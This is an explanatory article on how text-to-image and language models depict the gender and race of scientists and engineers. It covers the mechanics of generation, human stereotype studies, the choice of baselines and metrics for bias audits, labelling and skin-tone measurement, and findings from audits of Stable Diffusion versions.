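# Racial and gender stereotypes in AI-generated content about science and technology

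## What generative models are asked to do, and what counts as a stereotype

Generative AI models produce new pictures or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Text-to-image models produce pictures. Language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. People often ask for a picture or description of a scientist or an engineer without specifying a gender or race. The models fill in the missing details, and over many requests the results follow patterns, many of which match old stereotypes about who does technical work.

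Researchers call "a photo of an engineer" an occupation prompt, meaning one that names a job and states no gender or race. A photograph has to be more specific, and will normally show a face with a skin tone and an apparent age, clothes such as a hard hat or a blazer, and a background such as a building site or an office. Text can leave more unspecified. A story about an engineer can use "she", "he", "they" or no pronouns at all, and race may never come up unless a name hints at it.

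Researchers record the perceived gender and perceived race of the people in these outputs, based on how a viewer or classification software labels a picture or a name. They rely on perception because these people do not exist and have no identity to check.

A stereotype is a generalised association of a group with a role or trait, and it can only appear in a model's outputs as a systematic pattern. One picture of an engineer as a white man is not evidence of a stereotype, since many engineers are white men. Audits therefore run the same prompt dozens or hundreds of times.

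### How a prompt becomes a picture

Developers train text-to-image models on very large numbers of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. A text encoder, one component of the model, turns each caption into numbers that the rest of the system can use. OpenAI released a widely used text encoder, CLIP, in 2021. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs, adjusting it until the numbers for a picture were close to those for its own caption and far from those for other captions. Whatever tends to appear in pictures captioned "engineer" therefore affects the numbers for that word.

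Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise. During training, the software adds random noise to a real picture, from a slight amount to enough to hide almost all of it. A neural network receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the noise that was added. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure random noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the software removes a little of it, typically over a few dozen steps. The network uses the encoded prompt at every step, and a setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture, even with the same prompt.

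The network reduces its error by learning what pictures with a given caption tend to look like, so it learns what kind of face usually appears under a hard hat along with the hat itself. Gender is not a separate input in this process. Some newer generators, including the one OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025, produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. They also have to fill in details that the prompt leaves out.

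### How a language model arrives at a name or a pronoun

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The engineer picked up", it might give "his" 50%, "the" 20% and "her" 15%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

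The model can also choose the most likely token every time instead of sampling one. In the invented example, "his" would then always appear, even though the probabilities favour it only 50 to 15. Names work the same way but carry more information, because many readers infer race as well as gender from a first name and surname. An early name also affects much of the later text. After "James", the model will give "he" a very high probability for the rest of the story. Post-training, a later phase in which developers shape the model's behaviour to their own and users' preferences, changes all of these probabilities, sometimes by a lot.

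### How many appear, and how they appear

A group's representation is the share of generated people who belong to it. Its presentation is how its members look or come across, in clothing, expression, traits or tasks. A set of generated engineers can be skewed in representation because it contains very few women. It can also contain plenty of women and still be skewed in presentation, for example if they all smile at the camera while the men look at blueprints.

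Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, drew the same distinction between representation and presentation and measured both. In March and April 2025 they generated 1,344 portrait photographs with three models: DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. To measure representation, they asked for "a person", "a competent person" or "a warm person" and recorded the perceived gender of each face. To measure presentation, they asked separately for "a man" and "a woman" and measured how much of the frame the face filled, how far the head tilted sideways and how strongly the mouth curved into a smile. Earlier researchers linked a small face in the frame with less attention to a person's mind and more to the body, and interpreted a tilted head as a sign of low dominance.

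| Model (2025) | Women, "person" | Women, "competent person" | Men's faces fill more of the frame | Women's heads tilt more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 28% | Yes, the largest gap | Yes, the largest gap |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 42% | Yes | No significant gap |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 0% | No significant gap | Yes, a small gap |

DALL·E 3 came closest to an even split of men and women for "person", but it had the widest differences in how they looked. Midjourney produced women in 84% of its "person" images but tilted men's and women's heads about equally. Stable Diffusion had a similar surplus of women and showed no gap between men and women in how much of the frame the face filled. Every model was uneven on some measure, though a model that skews the number of men and women can still portray them similarly on a given measure, and vice versa. The portraits of "a man"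 and "a woman" were generated separately from the "person" images, so the comparison is between models rather than within one set of images.

Stable Diffusion produced 56 women in 64 images for the prompt "a person" but none in 64 for "a competent person". No prompt in the experiment named a job, so the results don't show how the same models depict engineers. They do show that the gender balance for one prompt can be a poor guide to the balance for another. Weinmann and colleagues define underrepresentation relative to the real world but test against a 50/50 split. These two baselines are nearly the same for "a person" but far apart for "an engineer".

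### What people picture

Researchers were giving people a version of the occupation prompt decades before generative models existed. In the Draw-A-Scientist Test, researchers ask a child to draw a scientist and then code the drawing. David Chambers collected 4,807 such drawings between 1966 and 1977, mostly from children in the United States and Canada. Only 28 of them, or 0.6%, showed a woman.

*The Development of Children's Gender-Science Stereotypes* (Miller, Nolla and colleagues, 2018) combined Chambers's drawings with those from 77 later US studies, for 20,860 in all. In the later studies, from 1985 to 2016, women made up 28% of the scientists on average. The share of women has clearly risen since Chambers's study, but it is much less clear whether it kept rising within the later period. Without Chambers's data, the trend narrowly misses statistical significance, and adjusting for the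 children's age and other differences between studies weakens it further. *Exploring the state of science stereotypes*, a review of 30 studies published between 2003 and 2018 that used a standard checklist to score the drawings, found students' perceptions largely unchanged.

The children's age made a bigger difference than the year in which they drew. In the post-1985 data, six-year-olds drew 54% of scientists as men and sixteen-year-olds drew 82% as men, which suggests that children learn to associate science with men as they go through school. The share of men also varied by job. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which 206 elementary school pupils drew a scientist, a veterinarian and a teacher. Men were 66% of the scientists, 40% of the vets and 25% of the teachers.

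Half of the scientists in the drawings wore lab coats, 38% had glasses or goggles, and 78% were indoors or in a laboratory. Coders also judged 79% to be white, but that figure may be unreliable. *Design-a-scientist avatar* (Joy, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) points out that a child who leaves the skin uncoloured on white paper may not mean to draw a white person.

Joy and colleagues avoided that problem in 2021 with an app in which 371 US undergraduates built a scientist on screen and then stated its gender and race. About 59% of the avatars were female and 70% were white. The sample explains a good part of this apparent break with the male default, because most participants were women, two thirds were white, and more than four in five participants of each gender made a scientist of their own gender. Children show a similar pattern when they draw scientists, with boys drawing men about 96%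 of the time and girls 58%. People asked to picture a scientist partly picture themselves, but a model has no gender or race to project, so its defaults must come from somewhere else.

Another way to study people's mental image of a scientist is to have them choose between faces. *Picture a scientist* (2025), from McMaster University in Canada, did this with a method called reverse correlation. The researchers averaged 30 faces, half male and half female, from four ethnic groups, and laid random visual noise over the result to make 300 pairs of slightly different faces. Twenty students picked the face in each pair that looked more like a scientist, and did the same for a hero, a genius and a person. The researchers averaged the chosen faces to make one composite for each word, and 251 other people rated the four composites without knowing how they were made.

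Raters judged the scientist's face the whitest of the four. The evidence on gender is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests, because the reported tests distinguish the scientist's face from the "person" face but not from the hero's or the genius's. The scientist also came last on 18 of 19 character traits, including funny, warm and, oddly, competent. Distrust of scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic may have played a part, according to the paper. The whiteness result is suggestive at best, because the composites draw on only 20 students, 16 of them not men, and the pooling method can inflate differences.

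It does fit with larger experiments on race and gender together. CU Boulder's *What does a scientist look like?* (2026) reports four experiments by the psychologist Sheba Aikawa and her colleagues with more than 1,100 white and Black participants. The participants estimated what percentage of white men, white women, Black men and Black women society sees as having traits typical of scientists, both positive ones such as "analytical" and negative ones such as "robotic". White men received the highest estimates every time. The usual gap between men and women nearly disappeared for Black people, and both Black men and Black women scored below white women on the positive traits. Although the participants were estimating society's views rather than giving their own, the results suggest that auditing a model by gender alone, or by race alone, can miss stereotypes that depend on both.

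### Word embeddings and image search

Computer scientists found the same associations in software well before chatbots. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often a few hundred, which an algorithm computes from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, and simple arithmetic on the lists reveals relationships between words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported that in embeddings trained on Google News articles, subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gave roughly the same answer as subtracting those for "homemaker" from those for "computer programmer".

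Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured whether sets of words were closer to male or female terms in an embedding trained on web text. Science words were closer to male terms and arts words to female terms, as in psychological tests of people. The gender associations of 50 occupation words also had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs in the United States. The embedding had learned both a stereotype and a fairly accurate picture of the labour market from the same text, and these measurements alone cannot distinguish the two.

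*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the people in image search results for dozens of jobs with US employment figures. The results broadly matched the workforce but slightly exaggerated its gender imbalances, and women made up a somewhat smaller share overall than in the real jobs. Whichever gender was in the minority in a job also tended to look less professional in the pictures. Later work that Weinmann and colleagues cite found that adding "intelligent" to a search for a person reduced the share of women further, much as "competent" did in all three image models.

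### Why science and technology make a good test

A model that produces mostly men in technical jobs may be copying the workforce or a stereotype. Comparing fields helps distinguish the two, because women's share of jobs varies. In the 2025 averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women held 19% of architecture and engineering jobs, 27% of computer and mathematical jobs, and 49% of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences. A model that faithfully copied the US workforce would therefore show mostly men as engineers but roughly equal numbers of men and women as scientists.

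The result depends on which workforce the pictures are compared with, though. In the European Union in 2025, women made up 40.8% of scientists and engineers but 52.5% of everyone employed in science and technology, a much wider category (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). Broad categories also hide large differences between fields. Miller and colleagues report that in the US in 2013, women held 49% of jobs in biology, 35% in chemistry and only 11% in physics and astronomy. "A photo of a scientist" could mean any of these fields. A prompt for a biologist or a physicist gives a much sharper test, because the pictures can be compared with the share of women in that specific job.

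## Measuring representation and stereotype separately

Even when they audit pictures of a single field such as physics, researchers need a baseline, meaning a share of women to compare the pictures with. They have used at least five: equal numbers of women and men, the actual workforce, people in training for the job, popular stereotypes about it, and the model's own training data. The same pictures can have too few women by one baseline and too many by another. Researchers also have to choose a formula. Some formulas measure only how many women appear, while others measure how closely gender correlates with the job.

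### Choosing a baseline

A parity baseline sets the same target share for every group. It needs no employment data, works the same way in every country and doesn't build past exclusion from a profession into the target for new pictures. It is harder to apply to race because the target depends on the list of categories. With four groups the target is 25% each, and adding a fifth lowers it to 20%, even if the pictures and the population stay the same.

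The argument for matching the workforce is accuracy. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer may reasonably expect a typical one. Pictures can also change people's beliefs about who does a job, according to user studies cited in the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026). On this view, a generator that shows women as half of all engineers misinforms people about a real imbalance. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) describes the dilemma that equal shares may give an untruthful picture, while accurate shares may perpetuate the stereotype. Most audits use US workforce figures, although people all over the world use the models.

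An aspirational target deliberately exceeds a group's share of the workforce. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of worker profiles written by four language models, cites psychological research on role models. People who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think it attainable, and role models who break the stereotype raise motivation and confidence. Showing more women in high-status professions than the workforce share could therefore do some good. The paper also warns of "diversity washing", which signals inclusion without reflecting real proportions. The role-model argument doesn't establish how far to exceed the workforce share, so it can't settle whether 30% or 60% of generated engineers should be women.

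Figures for students or recent graduates show who is entering a profession, whereas the workforce reflects decades of past hiring. Smith and colleagues found that some manual audits compare pictures with enrolment statistics. Generated people also tend to look young, which is another reason to make this comparison. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, estimated that the people two commercial generators produced from prompts such as "a person" had average ages of about 27 and 32. If generated engineers look equally young, recent graduates may be a fairer comparison than a workforce that includes people close to retirement.

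Only one baseline measures stereotypes directly. In a 2003 study, Kennison and Trofe asked people to rate occupations on a seven-point scale from mostly female to mostly male, and researchers still use those ratings. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) converts each rating into a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so a 4 becomes 50% male. Although these percentages look like workforce shares, they reflect the raters' impressions, not estimates of head counts. The ratings are also more than twenty years old and, as *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges, reflect Western perceptions.

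Training data are the right baseline for testing whether a model adds skew, but output that matches the data can still be undesirable, because the data may be badly skewed.

Suppose a model generates 100 engineers and 25 of them are women. The set is invented, but the baselines in this table come from actual audits:

| Baseline | Women's share | Difference | Verdict on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
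| Pictures of engineers in one training set | 25% | 0 | A faithful copy |
| US workforce, 2023 | 16% | +9 points | Too many women |
| Parity | 50% | −25 points | Too few women |

"Amplification" has the same problem. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which women were about 10% of the engineers in generated pictures, compared with 25% in the training pictures. That share is 15 points below the training data but only 6 points below women's share of engineers in the US workforce.

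### Distance, gap and rank

The simplest measure is the distance from an even split:

distance = |men's share − 50|

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), an audit of four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, uses a "stereotype score" that runs from 0 for an even gender split to 50 when everyone has the same gender. The score ignores direction, so 100 male nurses score 50, the same as 100 female nurses, even though an all-male set reverses the stereotype. A set of nurses that matched the US workforce, at 87% women, would score 37.

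Gupta and Brown also calculate the gap between the output and the workforce:

gap = women's share in the output − women's share in the workforce

A negative gap means that women's share of a job is lower in the model's output than in reality. Because gaps can be positive or negative, averaging them over many jobs can hide large errors. A model that overstates women's share of engineers and understates their share of nurses by 20 points each has an average gap of zero. The same gap also matters more for a smaller group. A shortfall of 9 points is modest for a group with 70% of the jobs but removes most of a group with 12%.

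With more than two groups, an audit needs a way to combine the differences. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) square the difference between each group's share and its target, then call the sum alignment error. If the target is equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin, a set of images with 70%, 20% and 10% scores about 0.21, and an entirely light-skinned set scores 0.67. A score of zero shows only that the images match the target someone chose.

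Rank correlation sets the size of the shares aside and compares only the order of the jobs. Kendall's tau, the usual version, takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether both lists put the same job ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The 106 jobs in Chen and colleagues' study make 5,565 pairs. Tau is 1 when the two lists are in the same order, 0 when there is no relationship between them and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.67 means about five pairs in six are in the same order in both lists.

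Researchers have used tau to test whether language models follow the labour market or people's ideas about it. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) compared the occupations that models linked to "he" and "she" with stereotype ratings and US employment figures. For "he", tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the employment figures. For "she", the values were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. Chen and colleagues also found that stories from ten newer models matched the ratings more closely than the employment figures.

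Some of this difference may come from the lists. Kotek and colleagues had used the ratings to select jobs for their study, which may have favoured a match with the ratings. Employment statistics also combine jobs that the raters scored separately, so "writer" and "author" have two ratings but a single workforce figure. A coarser list can't match a detailed ordering as well, even if it is just as accurate.

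Bas reached the opposite conclusion. She gave five OpenAI models short sentences about people at work, such as an accountant who prepares budgets, and had them answer "male" or "female". All five were closer to the workforce than to the ratings, and two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also in Chen and colleagues' study. The tasks differed, since naming a character in a story is not the same as guessing a gender when asked, and so did the formulas. Bas used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities P with a baseline's probabilities Q:

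divergence = sum over groups of P × log(P/Q)

Zero means a perfect match. This formula compares the shares, whereas tau compares only their order, so a model can be closer to the workforce by one measure and closer to the stereotype by the other. When a model's answers are lopsided, the formula also tends to give a lower divergence from a lopsided baseline than from an even one. A model that gives a 99% probability that an engineer is male has a divergence of 0.64 from an even split but only 0.13 from a workforce that is 84% male. Any report that models "align with" the workforce therefore needs to name the formula.

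### Concentration

A model can also return the same group nearly every time. This is modal output, and van der Linden and colleagues measure it in two ways. The top-one share is the proportion of outputs that belong to the most common group. Entropy describes how widely the outputs spread across groups:

entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log₂ p)

Here p is each group's share. With two genders, entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone has the same gender. An engineering workforce with 16% women has an entropy of about 0.63. If a model depicted 1% of engineers as women, the entropy would be 0.08. With four racial groups, the maximum is 2.

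Entropy ignores which group is in the majority, so 84% women and 84% men get the same value. It can still reveal a difference that an average hides. For example, if women make up 30% of the workforce in each of ten technical jobs, a model that returns only women for three jobs and only men for the other seven has an average gap of zero, but no job has a realistic mix. The model's entropy is 0 for every job, compared with 0.88 in the workforce.

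### Shift and slope

A model can add women to every job and leave the stereotype in place. To detect this, van der Linden and colleagues separate a shift, which changes a group's share across all jobs alike, from a slope, which measures how strongly the group's share in the output follows its real share from job to job. A simplified version of their method uses odds. If 20% of programmers are women, the odds that a programmer is a woman are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it, and it lets shares rise or fall without passing 0% or 100%. The model's output then follows a straight line:

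logit(output) = a + b × logit(workforce)

The shift is a and the slope is b. When a = 0 and b = 1, women's share of each job in the model's output matches their share in the workforce. A positive shift raises women's share in every job. A slope above 1 exaggerates the differences between jobs, a slope between 0 and 1 reduces them, and a slope of 0 gives every job the same share. At full parity, both a and b are 0.

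The illustration below applies two invented models to four real workforce shares, which Gupta and Brown took from the 2023 US employment figures. The first model has only a shift (a = 1.5, b = 1), and the second has only a steeper slope (a = 0, b = 2).

| | Workforce | Shift only | Slope only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among engineers | 16% | 46% | 3.5% |
| Women among programmers | 22% | 56% | 7% |
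| Women among scientists | 48% | 81% | 46% |
| Women among nurses | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| Average share of women | 43% | 70% | 39% |
| Average distance from 50% | 25 points | 22 points | 35 points |
| Kendall's tau with the workforce | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For engineers, the starting odds are 16 to 84, or 0.19. Adding 1.5 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 4.5, which gives odds of 0.85, or 46%. Doubling the logit squares the odds, which gives odds of 0.036, or 3.5%.

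The shift-only model generates far more women, but the order of the jobs by women's share stays the same, from engineers up to nurses. In the slope-only model, women's average share falls by less than 5 points, but the gap between engineers and nurses grows from 71 points to 94. An audit that reported only the average could easily miss this. Tau is the same for all three columns because the order never changes. The distance from 50% is also misleading here. By that measure, the shift-only model looks slightly more balanced than an exact copy of the workforce, even though 81% of its scientists are women.

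The result also depends on the scale. The shift-only model narrows the difference between engineers and nurses from 71 to 51 percentage points, which looks like a weaker stereotype. But the odds that a nurse is a woman are still 35 times the odds for an engineer, so the stereotype is unchanged when measured in odds. Using logits lets the share of women rise in every job without exceeding 100%, but people viewing the pictures don't see odds, and may well notice that nearly half the engineers are now women.

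Van der Linden and colleagues use a more elaborate regression than the one in the illustration, measuring the shift at the job with the median workforce share and giving less weight to unusual jobs. Their raw coefficients are not on the same scale as b in the illustration. For women, the raw coefficient is about 13, which they convert to a slope of 1.17. The shift at the median job can also differ from the average over all jobs. In their pooled results, women are over-represented on average but 6 points under-represented at the median job.

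A slope below 1 isn't necessarily an improvement either. Van der Linden and colleagues found such a slope for Black workers, but it was low because the models left them out of most jobs almost entirely, including jobs where they are well represented in reality. With so few Black people in the output, there was little variation for the slope to measure.

### Matching the prompt to a job category

Workforce comparisons depend on matching the words in a prompt to a category in the employment statistics. Gupta and Brown matched "scientist" to the US category for life, physical and social science occupations, in which 48% of workers were women in 2023. They estimate that women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. Suppose 18% of the scientists in a model's pictures are women and most of the pictures resemble physics laboratories. That share is 30 points below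 the figure for the broad category but only 2 points below the figure for physicists. If only 1% were women, the share would be far too low by either comparison, but the size of the error would still depend on which kind of scientist the pictures show.

Averaging two categories can make a baseline worse. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown combined janitors, who are about 29% women, with maids and housekeepers, who are about 89% women, and got a baseline of 46%, which is far from the share in either occupation. They acknowledge the problem and show that the share of women in their pictures was lower than even the share among janitors. Van der Linden and colleagues defend their own matches by noting that the jobs with the largest errors, such as housekeeper, have unambiguous names. They also got similar results after removing the most extreme occupations.

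Employment figures also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2025 omit October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, and are not strictly comparable with those of other years. If an audit switches baselines from one year to the next, a small change in the statistics could look like a change in the model.

Race can also be counted differently in employment data and in AI-generated profiles. In US employment data, a person can be counted as both white and Hispanic, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. For example, if 75% of a workforce is white and 15% is both white and Hispanic, a model could generate the same mix of people but label the second group only as Hispanic. It would then appear to underrepresent white workers by 15 percentage points. Van der Linden and colleagues allowed several labels per profile, but fewer than 1% of profiles had more than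 one. This difference in counting could therefore explain part of the large shortfall of white workers they report. The employment tables they used also don't break occupations down by race and gender together, so they couldn't check the share of Black women among engineers, for example.

### Labelling gender and race

People or software must label each output, and the labels contain errors. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program trained mainly on real photographs, to classify generated faces as men or women. One of them reviewed 50 images and agreed with the program on 48. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. They acknowledge this weakness but argue that only implausibly large and one-sided errors could make a balanced set appear 76% male. That is a good answer for the overall skew, but it is less convincing for differences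 of a few points between model versions, or for jobs where one gender is rare. If a set of 100 engineers contains three women and the program misreads 4% of the men as women, the measured number of women rises to about seven.

The program also has only two labels, so it must classify an androgynous person as a man or a woman. The audit then has no record that the picture was ambiguous.

How people are dressed can affect a classifier's count of men and women, which mixes presentation with representation. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to label people in a large public set of captioned web pictures. They found no confusion between men and women when they compared the labels with human judgements, but the gender classifier sometimes assigned a gender where people saw no clear sign of one. It appeared to rely on clothes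 when most of the body was hidden. If a classifier treats a hard hat or heavy work jacket as a sign of a man, a change in how an image generator dresses engineers could alter the apparent number of women.

Perceived race is much less certain. Two people labelled 648 images for Girrbach and colleagues, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

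kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the labellers used all the categories about equally, their kappa of 0.654 would mean they gave the same answer on roughly 70% of the images. They often disagreed about who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. The classifier agreed with the human labellers almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.638. A better classifier could therefore do little to resolve these disagreements, because there is no firm human judgement for it to match. Both figures may also be too high. Girrbach and colleagues selected the images using the classifier's own labels, and they report that agreement was lower in other studies.

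Studies of text often use names where studies of images use faces. Chen and colleagues asked for a main character's full name and used software to infer gender from it. They checked 3,000 stories by hand and found the software 98.8% accurate. Pronouns would have been less reliable, because some stories were in the first person and others had several characters. However, the gender associated with a name can vary by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. Van der Linden and colleagues avoided inference by asking the models to fill in gender and ethnicity as separate fields. This removes the classifier's errors but forces a model to specify details it might have left out of an ordinary story.

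### Measuring skin tone

Many image audits measure skin tone instead of guessing race. Nizam and Davis argue that skin tone is directly visible, while racial categories are social and hard to read reliably from a face. Skin tone and race don't correspond one to one, so an audit of skin tone can't establish whether a set of images of engineers has the right racial mix. Nizam and Davis use racial labels in some prompts, but they calculate alignment error only when the target is a distribution of skin tones.

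The obvious method, averaging the colours of the face, confuses skin with lighting. A warm lamp darkens and yellows the same face, and generators often add the soft, warm light of a film still. Balestri's method tries to correct for this in several steps:

1. Software evens out extreme contrast in brightness and blends the result equally with the original picture.
2. It treats the brightest parts of the background as white and corrects the colours of the whole image to match. Leaving the face out of this step prevents the software from neutralising the skin itself.
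3. It finds the face, straightens it and marks the area of skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
4. It sorts the remaining pixels into four groups of similar colours, takes the largest groups until they cover at least 36% of the skin, and averages them. This reduces the effect of glare and deep shadow.
5. It matches the average to the nearest colour on three reference scales.

One of those scales is the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist developed to describe how the skin of mostly white patients reacts to the sun. It distinguishes poorly between darker tones. The ten-step Monk scale covers a wider range, although lighting alone can change a face's rating by more than one step.

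Make-up can still distort skin-tone measurements after these corrections. Balestri measured darker skin on generated women than on generated men, but noticed that the women often had blush on their cheeks, inside the measured area. The difference may therefore reflect make-up more than skin tone.

The same audit shows why studies should report race labels and skin tones separately. Two generators that seemed to share a default when measured by race label differed clearly in skin tone. In early 2026, DeepFace classified about 96% of the people in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's output as white, and about 97% in GPT Image 1.5's. For the prompt "a person", 71% of the Gemini images fell into Fitzpatrick types III and IV, compared with 6% of the GPT images.

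### AI models as judges

Some researchers now use multimodal language models to label the pictures. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, tested three such models and 60 volunteers on real photographs with known positions on the Monk skin tone scale. When the scale's ten steps were grouped into light, medium and dark, GPT-5 mini's agreement with the reference labels had a kappa of 0.714. The volunteers averaged 0.34, and the best of them reached 0.60. Maurya and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 mini to judge more than 2,500 generated portraits.

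The comparison is less favourable to the AI judge than it looks. The volunteers answered an online survey that the researchers advertised with QR codes in university buildings, and trained labellers might well do better. The test also used real photographs, while the audit used generated faces, whose texture and lighting may differ, a limitation that Maurya and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, GPT-5 mini judged pictures from OpenAI's own image generator as well as from Google's and xAI's, and a judge from the same developer may have learned some of the same associations as the generator. Human checks on a sample of the generated faces would help with these last two problems.

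### Sample size and wording

Small samples can produce patterns by chance. For independent outputs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the group's share and n is the number of outputs. When the share is near 50%, the margin is 9.8 points either way with 100 pictures and about 22 points with 20. At that share, an auditor needs nearly 400 pictures for each job to tell whether a model is within 5 points of the workforce. Pictures made with the same wording or the same starting noise may resemble each other, which can make the real uncertainty larger than the margin calculated with the formula.

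Generating more pictures doesn't remove the effect of a prompt's wording. Balestri generated 400 pictures for each of four prompts that most people would treat as near-synonyms. With GPT Image 1.5, men were 99% of the results for "a human being", 92% for "an individual", 64% for "a person" and 28% for "someone". The margin of error for each figure is at most 5 points, so chance can't explain the differences. An auditor who used only one of these prompts could have reported an almost entirely male default or a mostly female one, even with 400 pictures.

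Gupta and Brown measure this sensitivity with the standard deviation of men's share across five wordings for each job. It averaged 9.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which they interpret as growing sensitivity to wording. But each wording had only 20 pictures, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points among independent samples of that size if a model's true share of men were 80% for every wording. Much of the measured sensitivity may therefore be noise, which also makes the increase between versions less certain than the averages suggest.

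By contrast, Van der Linden and colleagues generated up to 10,000 profiles for each job and model but used a single prompt. Their sampling error is tiny, but they acknowledge that another wording could change the results. Developers have since withdrawn some of the models in the audit, so nobody can repeat all of it with different prompts.

### Disputes over "stereotype" scores

Critics complain that many bias measures lack a definition of "stereotype". *Contaminated Collaboration*, a 2026 study of students writing with AI help, bases the label on workforce shares rather than on what people believe. It calls an occupation a female stereotype if at least 60% of its US workers are women, and a male one if at least 60% are men. By that rule, a job becomes a stereotype when women's share rises from 59% to 60%, even if nobody's image of the job has changed. Gupta and Brown's "stereotype score"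 instead measures distance from an even split.

People who use such measures at work have similar complaints. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports on interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluate systems that use language models. Eleven questioned whether public tools measure what they are supposed to, citing mislabelled data and conflicting definitions of harm. Eleven also found the tools too general for their own products. Half worried that a model might have trained on the questions in public tests and learned to pass them.

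Smith and colleagues criticise image audits on different grounds, arguing that researchers often confuse bias, a measured difference, with fairness, a judgement about what the result should be. In many audits, researchers name a target such as parity but never specify how close a model must come to it. Smith and colleagues want researchers to set a threshold in advance and to allow for uncertainty when they test whether a model meets it. They cite a 2023 audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within a band of 5 points around the US workforce share. A threshold makes an audit easier to act on, but someone still has to justify the target and the width of the band.

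Researchers who build or use these measures have mostly responded by limiting their claims. Van der Linden and colleagues present their workforce comparisons as descriptions and say that matching the labour market does not make a model fair. Gupta and Brown report the distance from 50% alongside the workforce gap, so readers can see where the two measures conflict. Nizam and Davis decline to name a correct target. Users of their system choose one, such as equal shares or published employment statistics, and the software records the choice and measures how closely the pictures follow it. This answers the complaint about hidden definitions but leaves the hardest decision to users, who may never have considered what share of engineers should be women.

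## Who appears in generated images of scientists and engineers

Several independent audits of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download, found that nearly all the engineers and programmers it depicted were men. Commercial generators vary more. In 2024 one produced mostly women when asked for a scientist, and in 2025 another came fairly close to an even split in jobs that men dominate, but most still generated almost only men for those jobs. The racial makeup of the generic people that models generate also varies widely, from about half white in one model to almost all white in others.

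### Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures of each of 20 jobs with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in all. Depending on the version, men made up 96–97% of the engineers, 97–100% of the programmers and 82–99% of the scientists. Women were most underrepresented among the scientists, where their share was 30 to 47 percentage points below the 48% of US science jobs they hold, a much larger share than they hold in engineering or programming. Part of this gap may come from comparing pictures of laboratories with a job category that includes psychologists.

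| Version (release year) | Men, all 20 jobs | Men, programmers | Men, nurses | White people, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (2022) | 77% | 100% | 35% | 57% |
| 2.1 (2022) | 77% | 98% | 41% | 57% |
| XL, or SDXL (2023) | 81% | 97% | 40% | 61% |
| 3 Medium (2024) | 70% | 100% | 42% | 62% |

Men's overall share rose up to SDXL and then fell, so Gupta and Brown conclude that a newer version is not reliably fairer. The fall made little difference in technical jobs. Between SDXL and version 3 Medium, men's share dropped from 65.5% to 45.2% in the ten jobs the audit classes as historically female. The overall averages imply that it fell only from about 96.5% to 95% in the ten historically male jobs. The newest version therefore added women mainly in jobs where people already expect to see them, and the gap between the two groups of jobs widened from about 31 points to 50. The gap in the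 workforce figures is about 61 points, so the newest version is also the more realistic of the two by this measure.

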